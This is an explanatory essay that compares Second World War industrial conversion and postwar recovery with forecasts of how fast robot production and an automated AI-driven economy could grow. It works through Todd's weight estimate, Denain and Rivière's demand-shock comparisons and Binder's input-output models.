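1. They measure how manufacturing wages changed after 1940 in counties with a new plant, relative to counties without one. They adjust the wages for each county's access to markets and its number of manufacturing workers, so that the result reflects local productivity.
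2. They feed this result into a model of the national economy in which counties trade with each other and workers can move or change industries.
3. They remove the plants' effect on productivity from the model and calculate how much worse off people would have been.

The first step gives a gain in local productivity of about 10 percent. This estimate depends heavily on how well the comparison adjusts for differences between counties before the war, such as how industrial and how urban they were. Without that adjustment, the same comparison shows a loss of about 20 percent.

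In the third step, the plants raise the welfare of Americans as a whole by 0.58 percent. The gain is largest in the Northeast, at 0.82 percent, and smallest in the South, at 0.28 percent. Even if the effect on local productivity were twice as large, the national gain would be only 1.2 percent. Jaworski and Yang also find that putting the plants in the most populous counties would have made welfare 0.74 percent higher than the actual sites did, but the government chose sites to win the war.

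A comparison between counties can't detect benefits that reached all of them equally, such as a new technology that spread nationwide. The model also leaves out investment in physical capital and the development of new techniques. The study is therefore better evidence about the places that had plants than about what the country as a whole learned from the war.

Field argues that most wartime learning concerned particular products, most of which the United States stopped making soon after the war or even before it ended. Learning to rivet a B-24 quickly did little to help a worker build refrigerators. The argument does not depend on Field's disputed finding that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, because even efficient bomber production would have been of little use once the orders stopped.

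He concludes that most of the foundations for the rapid growth of 1948 to 1973 were already in place in 1941. He assumes that without the war, productivity would have kept growing as fast as in the 1930s, which is hard to test. The two studies are compatible, since counties with war plants could gain relative to other counties even while national productivity stagnated.

### Britain, the Soviet Union and occupied Germany

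The United States could use the workers and factories released from the war effort to supply its own consumers because it had plenty of food, no war damage at home and no need to earn more foreign currency. Each of the other three countries lacked at least one of these advantages.

Britain cut its forces from about 5 million in mid-1945 to about 1.3 million two years later, and most of those who left found work. But Lend-Lease ended in August 1945, and Britain had sold many of the foreign investments that used to pay for its imports. It borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States and $1.25 billion from Canada, and sent much of its new civilian output abroad. Exports roughly regained their 1938 volume in 1946, but rationing continued at home, and in July of that year the government extended it to bread, which it had not rationed during the war.

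Two crises followed in 1947. In February, coal shortages during a severe winter cut off power to much of British industry and left about 2 million people temporarily out of work. In July, as the American loan required, the government let foreigners exchange newly earned pounds for dollars. So many did that the government stopped the exchanges after five weeks, with most of the loan gone, and then cut imports again.

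In the Soviet Union, the armed forces shrank from 11.4 million people in 1945 to under 3 million in 1948. Industrial output fell by about 16 percent in 1946, according to official figures, as arms plants switched to civilian goods. Food was a much more serious problem. Farms were short of men, horses and machines, and a drought in 1946 reduced the grain harvest to about 40 million tons, less than half the 1940 level. The government cut bread rations and took grain from hungry villages, while holding reserves and continuing to export grain. Most estimates put deaths from the 1946–47 famine at 1 million to 1.5 million.

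Occupied Germany had more usable factories than its ruined cities suggested, but industrial output in the American and British zones in 1946 was only about a third of its 1936 level. Bombing had wrecked the railways, the borders between the occupation zones separated firms from their suppliers, and the Allies limited what German industry could make. In spring 1946, the official ration in the British zone fell to about 1,000 calories a day, and workers missed shifts to look for food.

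German money bought very little at controlled prices, so firms bartered or hoarded their goods. After the currency reform and the end of many price controls in June 1948, recorded industrial output in the western zones rose by about half in six months. Part of that increase was production that firms had previously hidden.

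## Wartime conversion as a guide to robot production

American carmakers switched from making cars to making weapons in 1942, and began switching back in 1945. Several writers on advanced AI use the first switch to estimate how fast factories could produce robots once AI could control those robots well enough to do most physical jobs.

### Converting car plants by weight

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that converted car plants could make about a billion human-size robots a year if they turned out the same weight of machinery as before. Carmakers then produced more than 60 million cars a year, while robot makers produced only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots. He pointed out that the United States had converted its industry over several years during the Second World War without superhuman AI to manage the work. In his scenario,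 AI would also direct human workers through headsets, so that even untrained people could do skilled assembly.

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, sets out a similar calculation:

1. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms.
2. Converted plants might manage half that weight in robots, or 67.5 billion kilograms.
3. At 80 kilograms per robot, that makes about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

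The calculation estimates production capacity, but not how long it would take to reach. Todd bases his suggestion that factories could reach it in under five years on the wartime precedent. Without converted car plants, he expects the increase to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles annually, as Tesla's car production did in many years. At 30 percent annual growth, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the increase 2 to 10 times faster than past experience suggests.

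In 1942 the government ordered the weapons, but robots would need private buyers, so Todd also estimates their cost. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 when manufacturers make 10,000 a year. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20 percent, as happened with solar panels, a thousandfold increase would cut it to about $10,000. Todd thinks it could eventually fall to $2,000, because a humanoid uses far less material than a car. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour, and maintenance roughly doubles that. Electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects this to become negligible within six years. The total would then be below $1 an hour, a small fraction of wages in rich countries.

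Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Carmakers found in 1942 that an aircraft engine needed far more machining than a car engine. A commenter on Todd's post raises the same problem with robots, whose many joints need precise parts and careful calibration. The commenter also argues that production is limited more often by the flow of parts from several layers of suppliers than by the final factory, and expects the increase in production to take 20 years.

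Other forecasts use the same precedent. AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligent AI, describes a conversion like the one in the Second World War, but faster because AI manages it. In the scenario, special economic zones begin building factories in 2028 and produce a million robots a month by the end of that year. AI 2027 endorses the treatment in Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, which cites Todd. These forecasts therefore share much of their reasoning and should not count as independent estimates.

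### Whether aircraft output grew tenfold a year

In an online discussion of Todd's estimate, one participant tried to support it with wartime growth rates. He read the data as showing that combat aircraft production rose tenfold in the first one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. If robot output grew tenfold every year, it would rise from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

The aircraft figures don't support five years of tenfold annual growth. If robot output starts at 10,000, grows tenfold a year for two years and then doubles annually, it reaches 1 million after two years and 8 million after five. That is less than 1 percent of the billion that five years of tenfold growth would produce. If the first tenfold increase takes two years instead of one, output grows only about 3.2-fold in each of those years. Even annual doubling is too fast for the later part of the war, because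 total American aircraft output took two years to double from its 1942 level of 48,000.

### Growth before and after a demand shock

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) make a more careful comparison. They look for cases in which a sudden event forced manufacturers to expand production quickly, and compare the annual growth multiplier (the number by which output is multiplied each year) before and after each event. The last column shows the multiplier after the event divided by the multiplier before it.

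| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.70 |

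Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock accelerates growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Four of the six fall in that range, while synthetic rubber is far above it and drones are below it. The drone figure is surprisingly low, since production for the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and passed 2 million a year. This is possibly because the worldwide total includes many drones made for other purposes.

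To apply the range to robots, Denain and Rivière multiply a product's current annual growth multiplier by 1.4 and by 2.2. Manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and output was doubling every 10 months, a multiplier of 2.3. After a shock, the multiplier would be between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months, though Denain and Rivière give five to eight. For robot arms, drones and wheeled robots, which already have large markets, they expect doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

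Humanoid production is harder to forecast. It reached about 16,000 in 2025 and was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when output is about 200,000 a year and the shock arrives. At that rate, output grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 for three years gives roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which matches their rounded range of 10 to 30 million.

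Much of that increase comes from the assumed starting trend. With no shock, output that doubles every nine months would rise from 200,000 to about 3 million in three years. If the doubling time before the shock were 18 months, the same accelerations would give only about 2 to 9 million. The choice of cases matters even more. With the nine-month trend, the drone case implies about 5 million humanoids a year and the rubber case about 320 million.

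### Factories and gear reducers

Denain and Rivière check this forecast by asking what manufacturers would need to build the robots. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, without superintelligent AI or robots that build other robots.

Building new factories causes the first delay. In China, companies usually take 10 to 12 months to build one, and 6 to 9 months when they hurry. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production 8 months after construction started. Similar projects in most Western countries take at least two years, but an American company can retool an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Converting existing plants would therefore save a lot of time in the West but very little in China, where many of the robot makers and their suppliers are.

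A rough estimate of the floor space comes from RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory. Its target is 10,000 robots a year, though it makes only 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assume that a plant of this size could make 60 percent of the target, or 0.09 robots per square foot. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

These figures conflict with Todd's estimate. His weight comparison implies that a converted plant could make about nine robots for every car it used to make, while the floor-space comparison implies about one. If carmakers converted every plant in the world, they would produce roughly 840 million robots a year by the weight comparison, but only 80 million by floor space. The lower figure is based on a small factory that is far from its target, and a better layout might fit in more production. But it accounts for the space that assembly takes up, which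 the weight comparison does not.

Labor looks like a smaller obstacle. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factories, about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. Boeing's Seattle plant alone employed 39,000 people in 1943.

Parts are more likely to hold production back, especially high-precision gear reducers. An electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force. A reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. For some key parts, the table shows how many humanoids current world production could supply each year if other industries received none.

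| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for thighs and other load-bearing joints | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which track a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids if each uses six. That is still about 30 times the number made in 2025. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but tripling the output of reducers would not triple the maximum number of robots, because torque sensors and encoders would then run short. Robots with more dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers.

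Manufacturers can expand reducer production without the clean rooms that chip factories need. Denain and Rivière think output could quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and could grow 10- to 30-fold with one, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They don't test these estimates against how fast production of a comparable part grew in wartime. The American shortage of machine tools in 1941 is a reason for caution, since money alone could not end it quickly.

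Denain and Rivière's final forecast is for the end of 2030, three years after the shock. They consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the historical comparison, mainly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of fast growth. Drones depend less on special factories, and Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030.

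If humanoid output reached 5 to 10 million a year after three years, it would have to grow at least 10-fold in each of the next two years to reach Todd's figure of a billion a year within five years. None of the six cases comes close to that rate. Reaching a billion a year by then would require something absent from the wartime precedent, such as much better management by AI or large numbers of robots working in robot factories.

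### Where the comparison is weak

Denain and Rivière looked for events that led to rapid expansion, so their list leaves out cases where demand rose but production didn't. German munitions output, for example, stayed flat in 1941 while military spending rose, and American tank output in 1942 fell far short of Roosevelt's goal. A list of everything governments urgently ordered would probably show less acceleration and more variation than the cases in the table.

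Growth from a tiny base can also produce a large multiplier. Output of the main type of American synthetic rubber grew about 45-fold in 1943 and less than fourfold in 1944. An average over the whole program hides this slowdown. Humanoid production also starts from a small base, so a very high growth rate in its first years would be weak evidence about the growth rate once output reaches 10 million a year.

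The wartime expansion began with products that already worked, including synthetic rubber, but nobody has yet built a humanoid that can replace most manual workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this matters. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. He thinks manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but reliability does not improve on the same schedule. A robot that had to return to the factory every week would not be worth buying, however cheap it was to make.

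Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls robots. If so, better software could quickly make existing designs useful, and the wartime comparison would apply sooner. If Lee is right, manufacturers would need years to improve the machines before it made sense to build them in such numbers.

Government orders mattered too, since carmakers converted fully only after the government banned civilian production in 1942. A robot boom might not need a ban, because robots that cost less than $1 an hour to run would be extremely profitable. Denain and Rivière note that demand for such robots could be far larger than demand in any of the cases they examine. But Todd's full estimate requires carmakers everywhere to stop making cars, whereas the 1942 ban applied to one country. As cars became scarce, their prices would rise, giving some manufacturers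 a reason to keep making them.

Converting the entire car industry to robot production would affect only a small part of the economy. Shulman puts the industry at 2 or 3 percent of world output, while the military's share of American output peaked at 42 percent during the war. Ten million humanoids at $10,000 each would cost $100 billion, about 5 percent of the car industry's yearly revenue. The rest of the economy could supply the steel, chips and electricity without growing much.

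Output of one product can therefore grow much faster than the economy that makes it. American fighter production multiplied by 2.8 each year during the war, while American GDP rose by 28 percent in total between 1941 and 1943. Soviet tank output almost doubled each year even though Soviet GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942. Binder finds a similar difference when he models the beginning of an automated economy. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, but electricity generation takes about four years to double, and total output also takes several years.

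## Diverting output to war and reinvesting it in an automated economy

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow by building more of itself. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

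### The maximum growth rate

Suppose an automated economy's factories, mines, power plants and robots are worth 100 units and produce 60 units of new capital a year, after covering running needs and replacing what wears out. If the economy reinvests all 60, its capital grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. New capital starts producing immediately, so growth compounds within the year and the capital doubles in about 14 months.

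The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series, makes this calculation for 398 American industries. It assumes that robots and computers replace all workers but every industry keeps its current methods. The mix of industries that can expand together fastest has far more machinery, metals and construction than today's economy. At current operating hours, its maximum growth rate is 0.56 a year. If plants run around the clock, as they might in an emergency, the rate is 0.79. Construction delays, poorer ores and a shift away from fossil fuels lower the emergency rate to 0.59.

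These rates do not depend much on the price of robots. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If robots and computing cost ten times his central estimates, the economy still doubles in just over two years at current operating hours. Forethought uses two rougher methods to estimate that the number of robots could initially double in about a year.

Reinvesting less slows growth roughly in proportion. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services it supplied to people.

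### A small automated sector inside the existing economy

An automated sector would begin with almost no capital and would need supplies from the existing economy. In Binder's simplest model, the existing economy produces *Y* a year and hands over a fixed fraction *s* of it. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at its maximum rate *g*. Its capital *K* therefore increases each year by

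*gK* + *sY*

Starting from zero, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. If this requires capital worth *κ* years of output, *K* has to reach *κY*, which takes

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gκ*/*s*)

The table gives *T* in years, with capital worth three years of output, roughly the current American ratio.

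| Maximum growth rate | Share handed over: 0.1 percent | 13 percent | 45 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 22.7 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 a year | 12.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 a year | 6.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Binder's own rounded figures are close to the middle row, at about five years for a 13 percent share and about twelve for a 0.1 percent share. In that row, raising the share from 13 percent to a wartime 45 percent brings the doubling forward by 1.8 years. Keeping the share at 13 percent but making the maximum growth rate twice as high brings it forward by almost as much.

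The share of output diverted to the automated sector has a limited effect because that sector soon makes most of its own capital. The existing economy supplies about a fifth of the capital needed for total output to double if it diverts 13 percent of its output, and about two-fifths if it diverts 45 percent.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it uses a capital-to-output ratio of three. That ratio describes today's economy, which has a lot of housing and other capital that yields little output each year. If an economy can grow at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its own output, its capital can be worth at most 1.7 years of that output. With a ratio of 1.7, total output would double in 3.6 years at 13 percent and in 2.0 years at 45 percent.

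### Why 13 percent is a rough ceiling

Private investment is about 18 percent of American GDP, and about 13 percentage points of this go into buildings, equipment and housing. Binder treats 13 percent of GDP as a rough upper limit on what the existing economy could hand over, because most of the rest consists of consumer goods and services, such as hotel stays, that an automated sector could not use.

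The 13 percent ceiling is based on what the economy makes now, but factories can be converted to make other things. A similar calculation for the United States in 1939 would have put the limit on war output very low, because the military share of output was 1 percent and carmakers made no weapons. Four years later, the military share was 42 percent. The existing economy could likewise supply more than 13 percent if manufacturers converted consumer-goods plants to make machinery.

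Conversion would probably help less than it did in 1942, because services make up more of what Americans consume today. A restaurant has little equipment that can make machine tools. Its workers could move to a factory, but only if the factory had machines for them to use.

Handing over the full 13 percent would also shrink the existing economy, because much of today's investment replaces worn-out capital, though Binder's model treats that economy's output as constant. The loss would be modest, with output about 7 percent lower after 4.5 years at the 5 percent depreciation rate in the earlier example of capital run-down.

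### The 71-sector model

In Binder's more detailed model, a planner who can foresee the whole transition controls 71 industries. At each moment, the planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to add. Consumption of each kind of good cannot fall below its present level, and net exports do not change.

Industries grow at very different speeds. Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries, since it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size, because everything else requires energy.

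The table shows how many years energy output takes to double if plants run around the clock. Each row assumes a different maximum reinvestment share, including spending to replace worn-out capital. Each column assumes a different delay between spending resources on new capital and being able to use it.

| Maximum reinvestment share | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
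| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50 percent | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30 percent | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With a half-year delay, raising the maximum share from 30 to 50 percent saves a year. Removing the limit altogether saves only another 0.2 years. Raising the share beyond about 70 percent makes no difference, because growth then depends on how fast the industries that make machines and buildings can expand. The delay matters more, since the first half-year adds about 1.5 years or more in every row.

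With a 50 percent limit and a half-year delay, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. After the first doubling, the economy has most of the machinery and metals industries it needs.

These times are based on plants running around the clock. At today's operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with no construction delay and no limit on reinvestment, and longer with a delay.

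### Why reusing existing capital saves so little time

The American economy has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed capital. Binder lets the planner dismantle some of it and reuse the parts for new capital. This makes energy output double a few months sooner at most, even if the planner recovers the full value of everything it dismantles. Most existing capital makes things people still consume, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

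Carmakers in 1942 could reuse their plants for war production because the government had banned new civilian cars. Binder's planner cannot free up capacity this way, because the model does not let consumption fall. He also tested letting households postpone buying durable goods and found that it makes almost no difference. But durables make up less than 2 percent of consumption in the model, compared with about a tenth in the US national accounts, so the test may understate the gain from postponing them.

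The same assumption affects the finding that reinvestment above about 70 percent is useless. Households use electricity, steel and construction workers. If households cut consumption as much as the British did, more of all three would be available from the start to build power plants and factories. Binder's result therefore describes a transition in which nobody consumes less than today, and a government with wartime powers might do somewhat better.

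### Objections to the models

Dividing the economy into 71 industries can hide shortages of particular products. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that advanced computer chips would hold growth back, because chipmaking is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required, but accepts that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Wartime experience supports the commenter's concern, since the shortages of machine tools and aluminum in 1941 were hard to foresee from total spending figures. A similar shortage could affect humanoid robots, which today depend on a few kinds of gear reducer.

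Binder's calculation also assumes a planner who makes no mistakes. American planners in 1942 started more factories and weapons than they had metal to finish, even though they could consult some of the country's best economists. An automated economy might have much better information, but the calculation doesn't show that it would.

The detailed model begins with machines that can already do every job. Binder acknowledges that builders would first have to learn automated construction, which would add time. He also expects the economy to shift toward automation and capital goods before machines can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

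Some tasks might remain impossible to automate. Binder argues that output could still grow before these tasks limited it. If people are needed for one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so output can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. This assumes that freed workers are able and willing to do the remaining task. A country that still needed people for specialized surgery or chip engineering would reach the limit sooner.

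Other economists have studied the question with simpler models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes earlier forecasts for relying on the AK model, in which output rises in proportion to capital. Output also rises in proportion to capital in Binder's automated economy once it reaches its fastest-growing mix, though he derives this result from industry data. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that, under a range of assumptions, automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research were not automated.

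Vasco Grilo objects that calculating what is possible does not show how probable it is, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which shares an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026). *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. It warns against high confidence because the forecasts apply growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have observed them to work. Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

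### Weapons do not make more weapons

An army uses up its shells and loses its tanks, while a new machine adds to output every year until it wears out. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and consumes 60. If it spends the other 40 on weapons, its output is still 100 the following year. The table shows what happens if it instead holds consumption at 60 and reinvests the rest every year, assuming each unit invested adds 0.6 units to yearly output from the next year.

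| Year | Output | Consumption | Reinvested | Reinvestment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 percent |
| 2 | 124 | 60 | 64 | 52 percent |
| 3 | 162 | 60 | 102 | 63 percent |
| 4 | 224 | 60 | 164 | 73 percent |
| 5 | 322 | 60 | 262 | 81 percent |

The reinvestment share doubles in four years without anyone consuming less. In the terms used for the war economies, the whole increase comes from growth rather than diversion. A fixed level of consumption, including a subsistence floor, takes up a smaller share of output as the economy grows. The opposite happened in the Soviet Union in 1942, when output per person fell and basic needs took up a larger share of it.

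An economy can reinvest a high share of its output without wartime sacrifice. Britain's military share of output passed 50 percent mostly because civilians and investors gave up output they had been using. An automated economy could reach the same reinvestment share a few years later by holding consumption steady while output grew.

Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, builds a growth model in which military spending adds nothing to productive capital, so a higher military share of output leaves less to invest. In the simplest version, which uses illustrative values rather than estimates from data, an economy with no military spending grows by 1 percent a year, and one that spends a sixth of its output on the military doesn't grow. He then adds benefits from military research, which raise growth when military spending is low and disappear when it is high.

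A government that wants weapons later might still do best to build machines first. The economy in the table could make 200 units of weapons over five years by spending 40 a year. If it reinvested for four years and then converted its plants, it could make up to 262 in the fifth year alone. Binder's detailed model relies on a general form of this result, called the turnpike theorem. Over a long enough period, the fastest way to produce a lot of almost anything is to expand the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end.

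Building factories before weapons carries a military risk, because an enemy can attack in the meantime. The United States could build factories first because an ocean separated it from the fighting. A country facing invasion, like the Soviet Union in 1941, would have to make weapons immediately.

### Where the resources would come from

The wartime sources of output would not all be available again, and some would matter more than they did in the 1940s.

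An economy near full employment when automation begins would have fewer idle workers than the United States had in 1940, so it could not expand as easily at first. Mason, in *Talk on the Economic Mobilization of World War II*, warns against assuming too low a limit on output, because output responded to wartime demand much more than people usually believe. Machines may have more unused capacity than workers. In the 71-sector model without construction delays, running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling from 4.3 to 2.4 years, a larger gain than removing the 30 percent cap on the reinvestment share.

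**Extra labor.** Until there are enough robots, people will have to staff those longer hours. Binder expects rising prices to bring idle factories back into use and perhaps to draw more people into factory work during the early boom. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by roughly doubling what each worker produces, tripling firms' productivity through better management and doubling the number of manual workers.

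The tenfold estimate is very uncertain. It is based partly on differences between average firms and the best ones, which may have better equipment and locations as well as better managers. More workers also need more materials and machines. But if AI displaced office workers before robots were common, the economy could gain a large reserve of labor.

Letting old capital wear out would be more attractive in an automated economy than it was in wartime. In the earlier example, an economy that halved its spending on replacement freed 6 of its 100 units of output in the first year but lost about 0.75 units a year afterwards. If the 6 units go into automated capital that yields 0.6 units a year for each unit invested, they add 3.6 units a year, whereas weapons would have added nothing to offset the loss. The new sector would still need the power grid and the railways, so owners could not safely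 neglect those.

A single country could speed up its transition by importing machine tools and chips, much as Britain imported American weapons. Binder excludes this possibility by holding net exports fixed. Such imports would not speed up the transition for the world as a whole.

### Consent without a war

Broadberry and Harrison, in *The Economics of the Second World War*, describe a conflict that "demanded years of sacrifice and service from every citizen and every family". People accepted price controls, rationing and longer hours largely because they feared defeat and expected the restrictions to end. A growing automated economy has no equivalent to the end of the war, when reinvestment would stop being worthwhile. Each year, people could have more in the future if they waited a little longer.

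Reinvesting output in an automated economy would require less patience than the war did, because consumption could grow too. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption constant for long, but his results do not depend on this. Even if people consume 80 percent of output, energy production doubles in under six years, provided plants run around the clock and construction causes no delay.

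Investors could also divert resources without anyone's agreement. Binder expects them to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods before automation made them cheap. Keynes's plan was meant to prevent similar inflation. Without rationing or taxes to spread the burden, people who owned few shares and were losing their jobs would have good reason to oppose the diversion.

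Rivalry between countries could take the place of a wartime threat. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries of equal size whose economies can grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the second's output after two years. A government that feared its rival might press its people to accept a higher reinvestment share, even in peacetime.

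In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in expanding physical industry, even if they were slower to develop advanced AI. The wartime record on this is mixed. Stalin's government could take grain from hungry villages, but Hitler's avoided asking German civilians to work longer hours, and democratic Britain conscripted women before Germany made any serious attempt to mobilize them.

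The output also needs a buyer, and in wartime that was the government, which could keep ordering more weapons. A commenter on Binder's series asks who would want the output of an economy that doubles so quickly, if people remain in control and every product eventually serves someone's wishes. Others reply that arms races and grand projects have no natural limit. Binder also points out that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Lack of demand is therefore a better argument against decades of rapid growth than against the first few doublings, but demand for those doublings depends on poorer people having enough income to buy what the machines make.

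### Labor limits and construction time

By late 1943, the United States, Britain and Germany did not have enough workers for all their factories. Robots would remove this limit, because an economy could manufacture its workforce along with its machines. Building a factory would still take time, and the resources put into it would produce nothing until it was finished.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why this matters more as growth gets faster. Let *r* be the growth rate an economy would have if new capital started work immediately, and let *τ* be the delay in years. The actual growth rate *g* then satisfies

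*g* = *r* *e*^(−*gτ*)

The table gives the resulting doubling times, in years.

| Growth rate without delay | No delay | Half-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 a year | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 a year | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Making capital twice as productive halves the doubling time if there is no construction delay, but shortens it by only about a third if the delay is two years. When delays are long, speeding up construction is more valuable than improving the machines.

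The delay in these models is the average time between spending resources and being able to use what they build. It is shorter than the construction time because builders install the last machines months after they use the first steel. If spending is spread evenly over construction, the delay is about half the construction time, so a factory that takes a year to build has a delay of about six months.

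Better methods could still raise growth. Binder's third part estimates a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year if an automated economy used existing or older technology in the ways that suited it best. Such an economy would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. It would also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years would do most of its work after the economy had grown so large that the machine added little to it.

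Some of the methods Binder considers date from just after the war. He calculates that the maximum growth rate of an economy with free labor has fallen by more than half since 1947, because American industry has increasingly used machinery to save labor. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers but less capital per ton than a modern one. If robots were cheap, the older mill could be the better choice.

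Binder's faster estimates assume that AI eliminates all regulatory delays and that every project matches the shortest construction times ever achieved. Wartime governments also removed legal and financial obstacles, but Willow Run still took more than three years to reach its highest monthly output, partly because designs changed, workers were scarce and they had to learn to build a new product. Robots could ease the labor shortage and shorten the learning period, since every robot could use what one had learned, but design changes would still interrupt production.
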